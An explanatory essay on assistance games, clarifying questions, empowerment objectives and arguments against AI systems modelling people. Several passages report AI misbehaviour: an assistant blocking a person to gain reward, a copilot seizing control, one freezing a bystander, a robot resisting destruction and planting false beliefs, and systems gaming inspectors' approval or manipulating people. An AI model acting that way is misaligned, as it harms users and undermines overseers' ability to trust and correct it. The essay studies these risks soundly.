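Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each item is worth 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects the person to act this way would infer from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

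In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, a robot also did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that only collected the most reward. A person first steered the robot around a grid, and then the robot moved on its own.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a person can teach a robot their goal in a single move. For example, someone building with blocks may have two first moves that are equally good for the task. A robot using ordinary inference learns nothing from the choice between them. But if the person chooses the more informative move, and the robot expects this, the robot can learn from the same choice what to build.

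In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study harder games, in which a person and an assistant interact many times. Their algorithms guarantee that, over a long enough period, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case limit, so a pair may do much better in practice.

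### When asking beats acting

Suppose the woman who wants her three o'clock meeting moved hasn't said why. Her assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she has to leave the office, in which case the meeting should be tomorrow. Otherwise she needs more time to prepare, and half past four would be best. The right time is worth 10 to her, the wrong time is worth 0, and having to read and answer a question subtracts 1.

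| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Moves the meeting to tomorrow without asking | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Asks, then picks the right time | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Asking is better here, and would remain so until the assistant was more than 90 per cent sure. But if she can correct a wrong choice with a loss of only 2, acting first is worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. If the move would notify twenty clients, raising the loss to 8, acting first is worth only 6.8 and the assistant should ask.

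A question is also worthless if no answer would change what the assistant does. Asking whether she is leaving for the school or the dentist would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about her plans, but the assistant would move the meeting to tomorrow either way.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into assistants based on language models. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might want and to score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking.

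In one test, an assistant prepared meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences. A model that the benchmark's creators had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a question-answering test, when simulated users could make corrections, REVOIR relied on them more and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods needed more.

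Extra reasoning did not replace this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few clarifying questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer. Coding agents also tend to stop asking questions before they have the information they need.

REVOIR accounts for the user's effort, but someone has to specify how much effort a question requires. In the question-answering test, the assigned effort depended on the number of words, and in the kitchen it was a tiny fixed amount. Answering a question takes far more effort for a driver who has to pull over to type "half past four" than for someone at a desk. An assistant that assumes the same effort for both will ask the driver too often.

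### Learning to help someone build a house

Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The space holds 1,100 blocks, and there are over 20,000 possible actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

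The researchers first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant had to learn both what the person was building and how to help from the same noisy score, which also depended on the person's moves. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from choice. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by looking ahead. AlphaZero knows the rules and can see the whole board, but a building assistant knows neither the plan nor the person's next move. AssistanceZero handles this in four steps:

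1. A neural network looks at everything the two players have done and estimates which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house.
2. The same network predicts what the person is likely to do next.
3. A search program tries out possible sequences of moves. It draws the person's moves from the network's predictions and scores each sequence by its average reward over the houses the network considers possible.
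4. The assistant makes a move that did well in the search. Training then adjusts the network to favour such moves and to predict the plan, the person's actions and future rewards more accurately.

The table shows results on houses not in the training data. The "person" is a program trained to imitate human players.

| | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
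| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With the best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the assistant and the simulated person finished more of the house, and the person did about a fifth less work. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to choose good moves without it.

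The best version of PPO received points only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could score more by doing the work itself and stopping the person from building. Sharing the reward removes that incentive.

Sixteen human players also tested AssistanceZero. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with three different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate human assistants. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove the other wrong ones.

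The imitation-trained network learned in much the same way as a chatbot does in the first stage of training after text prediction. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The study is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful help even when the number of possible goals is enormous, but it does not show that they would produce better chatbots than current training does.

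Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot this way. The messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Fooling the user would earn no reward, because the judge would check the assistant's work against the real goal. REVOIR uses the same kind of game to decide what to do during a conversation, rather than to train the model.

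But the judge could reward only what the description included, so the descriptions would have to state the motives and circumstances that people leave out of real requests.

### Asking a language model what a person would do

A program can do inverse planning by calculating the best plan for each candidate goal, but this soon takes too long, and people may not follow the best plan. A language model can instead estimate what someone with a given goal would do, based on its training text about people pursuing goals.

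*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a building task inspired by the game La Boca. A person and a robot arm build one structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and it has to match both pictures.

The robot considers four pictures the person might have. For each, a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicts what the person would do and compares the predictions with what they have done. If all four pictures start out equally likely, and the model rates the person's last move as four times as likely under picture A as under each of the others, the probability of A rises from 25 to 57 per cent. The language model then plans the robot's next move, and a conventional program rejects impossible moves, such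 as leaving a piece hanging in mid-air.

Five graduate students tried the robot with and without this estimate of their goal, finishing in an average of 5.2 steps with it and 6.4 without it. Their trust in the robot averaged 84.9 with the estimate and 81.1 without it, up from 68.6 before the experiment. These differences are too small to be conclusive with only five people, especially as the robot updated its estimate just twice per task. However, the average probability it gave to the correct picture rose with each update. Its planning was less impressive, as language models playing both sides in a simulation finished only six of ten structures within 15 steps.

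In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a language model proposes possible goals, and those it proposes more often start with a higher probability. The robot then checks which goal best matches the direction in which the person pushes a joystick. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines evidence from actions and conversation. One of its comparison methods prompts a language model to play the user under each candidate goal, then adds and drops goals as the conversation continues.

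Adding goals matters because Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of a goal that isn't on the list. If someone reaches for a mug to put pencils in, and a language model lists only making tea and making coffee as possible goals, the robot will become more and more confident in one of two wrong answers. The model's predictions may also be systematically wrong. Language models have predicted that people choose between gambles more rationally than they do, and a robot that relies on such predictions may mistake a person's slip for a change of goal.

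### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that behaviour reveals too few of a person's values. In the paper's example, most people have never had to get a scorpion out of their bedroom, so nothing they have done shows that they would mind one. This problem grows with an AI system's power, because a system that can affect more things needs to know what people think about more things, including events that have never happened.

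People can easily infer some of a stranger's values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. Many values are instrumental, meaning that people hold them for the sake of something else. An AI system could therefore infer values from other values, as well as from behaviour.

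In the paper's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An inverse reinforcement learning system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no reason to warn her about an outbreak at her office. A system that represents why she got vaccinated could infer that she wants to avoid flu and would welcome the warning.

De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome by adding its intrinsic value, r, to the difference the person believes it makes to other things they care about. When flu is the only other thing affected, the formula is:

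V(vaccinated) = r(vaccinated) + expected value if vaccinated − expected value if not

Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, and its intrinsic value to her is −2 because it gives her a sore arm. Its total value to her is −2 + (−5) − (−20) = 13. If she thought the vaccine did nothing, the total would be −2 and she would not get vaccinated.

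To use the formula, the system must know what Miriam believes and what she values for its own sake, but her visit to the clinic doesn't directly show either. She may fear flu, want to protect her grandmother or work for a hospital that requires vaccination. Each explanation fits what she did, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do next year if she changes jobs. The same ambiguity that prevents a system from inferring values from behaviour therefore also arises when it tries to infer the reasons behind those values.

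Inferring values from other values works for the scorpion because almost any plausible set of basic values gives the same answer. The same is true of large catastrophes, so de Font-Reaulx is probably right that a capable system could easily infer that people want to avoid them. This kind of inference is much less helpful when basic values conflict. If a system knows that a man values both money and his elderly parents, it can't tell from that alone whether he would take a better-paid job 500 kilometres away from them.

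De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If a man values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, an assistant could buy his cigarettes or act on what he would want if he knew the risks. The formula can represent both options but doesn't determine which one the assistant should take.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The man with the job offer may have no settled preference for a system to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures one against another. A reward function assumes such a scale, because it gives every outcome a single number. The paper accepts that assumption for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price, but rejects it for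 an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

They give two further reasons why preferences make a poor target. First, preferences change, and not only because people learn new facts. Someone may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or stop wanting things that an oppressive environment has put out of reach. An assistant that serves only current preferences may keep people as they are, while one that serves future preferences may have an incentive to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Second, a person's preferences depend on other people's. A parent's wishes for a child, for example, are not only about the parent's own life.

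*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a society where norms are changing and many users have personal assistants. It suggests that assistants that closely represent their users' past values may slow those users' adaptation to the new norms. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

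Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. In the researchers' view, a good general-purpose assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants. It informs the person about hard choices and leaves the decision to them. It respects their values, which may conflict with their immediate request, lets those values develop, and refuses to harm others.

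They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, even though developers describe them as human preferences.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that AI systems take on many roles, from medical scribe and tutor to friend and romantic partner. The same behaviour can be right in one role and wrong in another. A tutor may teach well by holding back the answer to an equation, but an accountant's assistant who does this is no help.

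The proposal depends on people agreeing about these standards, and there is evidence that they don't. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, shows that even when people say they want truthfulness, they define it in conflicting ways. They disagree openly about how humanlike a model should be and how strict its safeguards should be. Norms also change, partly because of AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) suggests that widespread use of AI systems may gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency, which would change how they judge those systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find much the same problem in preferences.

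Professional rules can work even when many people dispute them, as the rules for doctors and lawyers do. But those rules developed over centuries of experience with human professionals, and an AI system may work for a hundred million people at once, which no human secretary has done.

Role standards do not remove the need to model the person either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, and they recommend structured models of human decision-making. Their proposal changes what the assistant does with its conclusions. If it concluded that the man slightly preferred the new job, it would not accept the offer for him. It might tell him what the flights home cost and ask how often he would want to visit.

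### From simulated people to real ones

A system that relies on a model of people will help real people only if the model resembles them closely enough. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of Minecraft players, four of which appear in the table. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted the moves of people building alone, so lower is better.

| Model of the player | Prediction error | House completed alone in 20 minutes |
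|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 100% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real people | – | 95% |

The two models that assumed rational or nearly rational players were the worst at predicting people and produced the least effective assistants. Pure imitation predicted single moves best, but its small mistakes accumulated until it fell far behind real builders. Imitation combined with planning predicted moves almost as well, worked at a human pace and produced the best assistants. The imitation data came from only 18 recordings of five people, so a human model can be useful without much data, at least in a simple world.

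In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid simulations, a robot learned most from a person's behaviour when it assumed the person made a moderate amount of error. When it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, it couldn't distinguish between goals that led to the same best path.

Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment shows how badly a system can do with a partner unlike the one it trained with. Besides the language-model robot, they tested one trained by reinforcement learning with another program as its partner. In simulation, the two programs finished every structure, in an average of five steps. When the robot worked with the five students, four gave up in frustration and one finished.

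Language models that play users may be unrealistic partners too. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that prompting an assistant model to act as a user works poorly, and that assistants performed worse in conversation with a more realistic model trained on messages from real users. REVOIR's results come entirely from simulated users, so they may be too optimistic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their question-answering simulator against human judgment, and people agreed with its decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. They also found that REVOIR performed reasonably well when its model of the user was inaccurate, but they leave tests with real users to future work.

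Even the Minecraft study, which included real people, gave every player a complete plan of the house. A couple planning a real kitchen may want an island until they see the price, then realize they never much liked the old layout. In the standard assistance game, θ never changes, so the assistant can treat the couple's change of mind as a mistake or as evidence of what they wanted all along, but not as a new goal.

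## Helping people without modelling what they want

An assistant that doesn't know whether a couple want an island in their new kitchen can still take out the old units, check where the pipes run and find a builder who is free in March. This helps them whichever kitchen they choose, even if they change their minds. If an assistant could always help in this way, it would not need to infer what anyone wants.

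Researchers make the idea precise with empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that assistants should try to increase the person's empowerment. In its example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal mistakenly chooses B, while one that maximises empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

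The usual definition is:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here, s is the current state, A is a sequence of actions the person could take over the next T steps, and S_T is the final state. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much can be learned about the final state from the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. When the effects of actions are fully predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different final states the person can bring about, so two usable doors give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. If the doors opened and closed at random whatever the person did, there would be many possible final states but 0 bits of empowerment.

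### Clearing the way

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid. A simulated person headed straight for a goal, and an assistant could move the blocks in the way, which were too heavy for the person. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
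|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never moved the block. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but the person needed almost twice as many steps with it as with an assistant that had a short, correct list of goals.

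Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with two software copilots that could override their controls, for 50 games each. Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the right site, which they could not see. One also received a small bonus for empowerment, which the researchers estimated by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. People landed successfully in 33 per cent of games with this copilot and 17 per cent with the other. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. This copilot was also rewarded for landing, so the study shows that empowerment is useful alongside a reward for a known task, but not that it can replace that reward.

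### A guarantee about the average goal

Considering everything a person could do quickly becomes impractical. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore measure only the influence of what the person tends to do, which they call effective empowerment. Their assistant learns to increase it in three steps:

1. It learns to predict later states from the current state, its own action and the person's action.
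2. It learns to make the same predictions without knowing the person's action.
3. It earns a reward when the first prediction gives a higher probability than the second to what happens later.

If an outcome has a probability of 80 per cent given the person's action and 40 per cent without knowing it, the ratio is 2 and the action provides 1 bit of information about the outcome. If the assistant stops the person's action from affecting the outcome, the two probabilities are the same and the assistant receives no reward.

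Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a cooking game, where the assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 39 with one that inferred the partner's reward, and 69 with one that moved at random. Their assistant's lead was smaller in the other two kitchens. The reward-inference method was a weak baseline, since it scored barely higher than random moves in those two kitchens and much lower in the cramped one.

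They also proved a link between influence and getting what one wants:

J ≥ (e / β) × √E

J is the average reward the person achieves, E is effective empowerment, β is the error parameter of a Boltzmann-rational person, and e is about 2.718. Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, that rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states.

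That last assumption is the least realistic. In a kitchen, it would mean that a person is as likely to want to stand in the broom cupboard as to reach the sink. The guarantee also covers only the average over all these goals. An assistant could raise the average by opening ten doors the person doesn't care about and blocking the one they need. And a higher minimum does not ensure that the person's actual reward goes up.

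### Finishing only what is predictable

Coding assistants often start well, then guess wrongly what the programmer wants and write a long passage that the programmer has to repair. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to stop before the programmer's next decision. They cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to calculate how likely each remaining token was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold.

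Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the next four tokens have probabilities of 99, 98, 95 and 40 per cent. The first three together have a probability of about 92 per cent, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 37 per cent. The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The connection with empowerment is that a token can't reveal more about the rest of the program than the uncertainty about the token itself:

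I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Typing something predictable therefore gives a programmer little influence, and the assistant can take it over. But typing something unpredictable doesn't always give the programmer much influence, because a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on attempts at 4,138 programming problems, all written by a language model, then tested them with language models playing the programmer. With one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the best rival version. The rivals included assistants trained to write continuations of a fixed or random length, so the gain did not come only from training on code or keeping suggestions short.

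Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. One had the extra training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens at a time.

| | Trained to stop at decisions | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by participants | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average suggestion length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
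| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but perhaps only because it interrupted them less and wrote half as much each time. It also did not stop at every decision. The threshold was about 80 per cent in the simulations, but the researchers lowered it to about 6 per cent for this study after a pilot, so the assistant learned to make many guesses.

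A line of code can be predictable and still need a decision. For the online checkout that kept timing out, an assistant trained this way would probably write code that simply retries the payment, and customers would pay twice.

### What an empowering assistant still has to know

None of these assistants estimates what a particular person wants, but they all rely on assumptions about what people can do or are likely to do. Du and colleagues' robot needs a model in which the person can't fit through door A. If its model wrongly allowed a wheelchair user to climb stairs, it would calculate no benefit from putting down a ramp. Myers and colleagues' assistant has to observe the person's actions, which they admit can be difficult in practice. Ellis and colleagues use a language model to predict what the programmer will type. If Andreas is right that models infer a writer's intentions in order to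 predict text, that model may implicitly represent the goal that the method was designed not to need.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, state this requirement openly. They object that the usual measure counts influence over what happens without asking whether people could use it to achieve their goals. Their alternative is:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

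The sum runs over every goal g the person might have, and C(g) is the probability that they would achieve it, reduced for delay. Squaring C(g) favours reliable options. Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50 per cent chance of achieving each has −1 bit. To calculate C(g), the robot needs to predict what the person would do if they had each goal, including their mistakes.

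A robot that maximises the usual measure would offer as many options as possible. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the best number of options for a Boltzmann-rational person is about e^β − 1, which is six when the error parameter β is 2. If the option they want is worth 1 to them and the others nothing, they will pick it about 60 per cent of the time from a menu of six but only 13 per cent of the time from a menu of fifty. Similarly, in one of their examples, the robot asks the person to confirm an order once if they give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time.

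A robot that aims to empower someone does not need to know their values, but it still needs to know their abilities, habits and circumstances. It is impossible to infer values from choices alone, since a choice could reflect either the person's values or a mistake. The robot avoids this problem because it only needs to predict behaviour, and it can check its predictions against what the person does.

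### When more influence is not what someone wants

Maximising people's influence can conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday once they have a child, though nobody would want an assistant to stop them from starting a family. The same conflict arose in Lunar Lander when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight. The copilot took over and hovered, because landing would have left the lander with far fewer places it could go.

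People sometimes ask for fewer options. A man trying to stop gambling might tell his assistant to close his betting accounts and block new ones. An assistant that only tried to keep as many options open as possible would leave the accounts open. Heitzig and Potham's robot would do better, because closing the accounts for good is one of the goals he might have, and he can't achieve it if the robot never obeys. It might ask him to confirm first. But if he hasn't asked for help, the robot has no reason to think he would be better off without the accounts, whereas a friend who knew what he wanted might offer to close them.

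An assistant also has to consider people other than its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user on a small grid while a bystander pursued separate goals. Each row of the table shows how often, across 100 layouts, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
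|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first two differences are not statistically significant, but the last two are. The assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already modelled those movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Inferring one person's goal can thus make an assistant worse for others. When Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the influence of both people, the bystander often benefited, but the user reached fewer goals.

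For chatbots, influence depends more on who makes the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes give good ratings to conversations that could reduce their control over their own lives, for example because the chatbot made a value judgment for them. A model trained to predict preferences did not strongly favour such replies. But if ratings mostly record how satisfied people are at the time, training on them may also do little to prevent such replies. The paper suggests including empowerment in the training. To do that, developers would have to distinguish someone who wants a quick recommendation from someone who is handing over a decision they will later wish they had made themselves.

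Heitzig and Potham also expect that, in most versions of one simple model, their robot would resist being destroyed because the person would permanently lose its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham have not tested the robot, and they are unsure whether such behaviour would be undesirable when it increases people's power. But a robot needs a model of people's beliefs to mislead them like this.

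### The case for not modelling people at all

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, argues that researchers should try to build some advanced AI systems that do not model people at all. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, and its main argument is about checking an AGI's work.

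In their example, a city uses an AI system to design its public transport. Engineers first test the system on invented cities, and its designs look good to them. If the system has a model of transport but not of people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that appeals to the engineers more than it helps passengers.

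Suppose, for illustration, that half of the system's designs are good, and that inspectors approve 95 per cent of good designs and 10 per cent of bad ones. An approved design then has about a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the system learns what impresses inspectors, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad designs as a result, that chance falls to 54 per cent. Their approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though they are as careful as before.

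Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They accept that removing the human model would not remove the problem. If engineers keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the system, they may eventually produce one whose faults they can't see. But engineers would do this far less often than a training algorithm adjusts a system to win approval, so Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be weaker.

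Their second argument is that a programming error would be more dangerous in a system that understands people. If a mistake reversed its goal, a system that solved abstract puzzles would just solve them badly, whereas one that represented human values might work against those values. Empowerment has a similar weakness. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing one sign would make an assistant reduce a person's influence.

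An accurate model of people would also help a system hide what it was doing or manipulate its users. Removing its detailed knowledge of individuals would make manipulation harder but would not prevent it, since o3 persuaded many people without finding out what they valued.

Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why their proposal is difficult. Someone has to tell the system exactly what to do, and people usually leave out things they care about. A transport system is for passengers, so the task itself is hard to describe without describing people. Puzzles, too, contain some information about the people who wrote them. Even if a system without human models solved a difficult technical problem, people would still have to use the solution well.

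### What people lose when a system knows nothing about them

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models would also mean giving up human feedback on how a system reasons. Developers can reward a physics system for predictions that match experiments without teaching it anything about people. If they also reward it for reasoning in ways they approve of, it will learn something about what they approve of. But if they reward only results, they have no control over how it gets them.

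Garrabrant agreed that both approaches were risky. A system that had to work out for itself how to reason might do so in ways that nobody could follow. But his main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He now thought that inspectors might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but that it would be much harder to tell whether a system was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. If a system was not supposed to think about people at all, any sign that it was doing so would be a warning.

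Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold but a sales system's by only 1 per cent, though he stressed that he had made up the tenfold figure. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he warned that a far more capable system might try to acquire more resources, start learning about the outside world and quickly come to understand people, at which point its earlier ignorance would no longer protect anyone. Shah and Garrabrant both thought the approach was unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because he wasn't satisfied with any of the alternatives, whereas Shah thought that human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

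### Where the proposal still applies

Kumar and Garrabrant noted that an AI system trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop a model of people than one trained in a computer-generated world. The most widely used systems now learn from human text, and experiments have found that such systems represent at least some of what writers believe and intend. It is too late for these systems to avoid human models altogether, but developers can still limit what a system knows about the people who check its work. The coding agents in *SWE-Clar*, for example, could not see the tests their programs had to pass.

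The proposal fits narrow scientific systems better. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It needs information about molecules, not about the biologists who use it. Those biologists can compare its predictions with measurements. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves are another example. But many AI systems that do mathematics are language models, which learned from human text before developers trained them on problems with checkable answers. They do not meet Kumar and Garrabrant's condition, even if nobody uses them for conversation.

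In mathematics, people can check an AI system's work independently with a proof-checking program, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Knowledge of human psychology won't help the system get a false step past the program. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, because the program would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

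The city's engineers can check the predicted journey times with a traffic simulation, and the system can't change the results by arguing for a slow route. But to find out whether residents would put up with trains passing their bedroom windows at night, the engineers would have to ask them.
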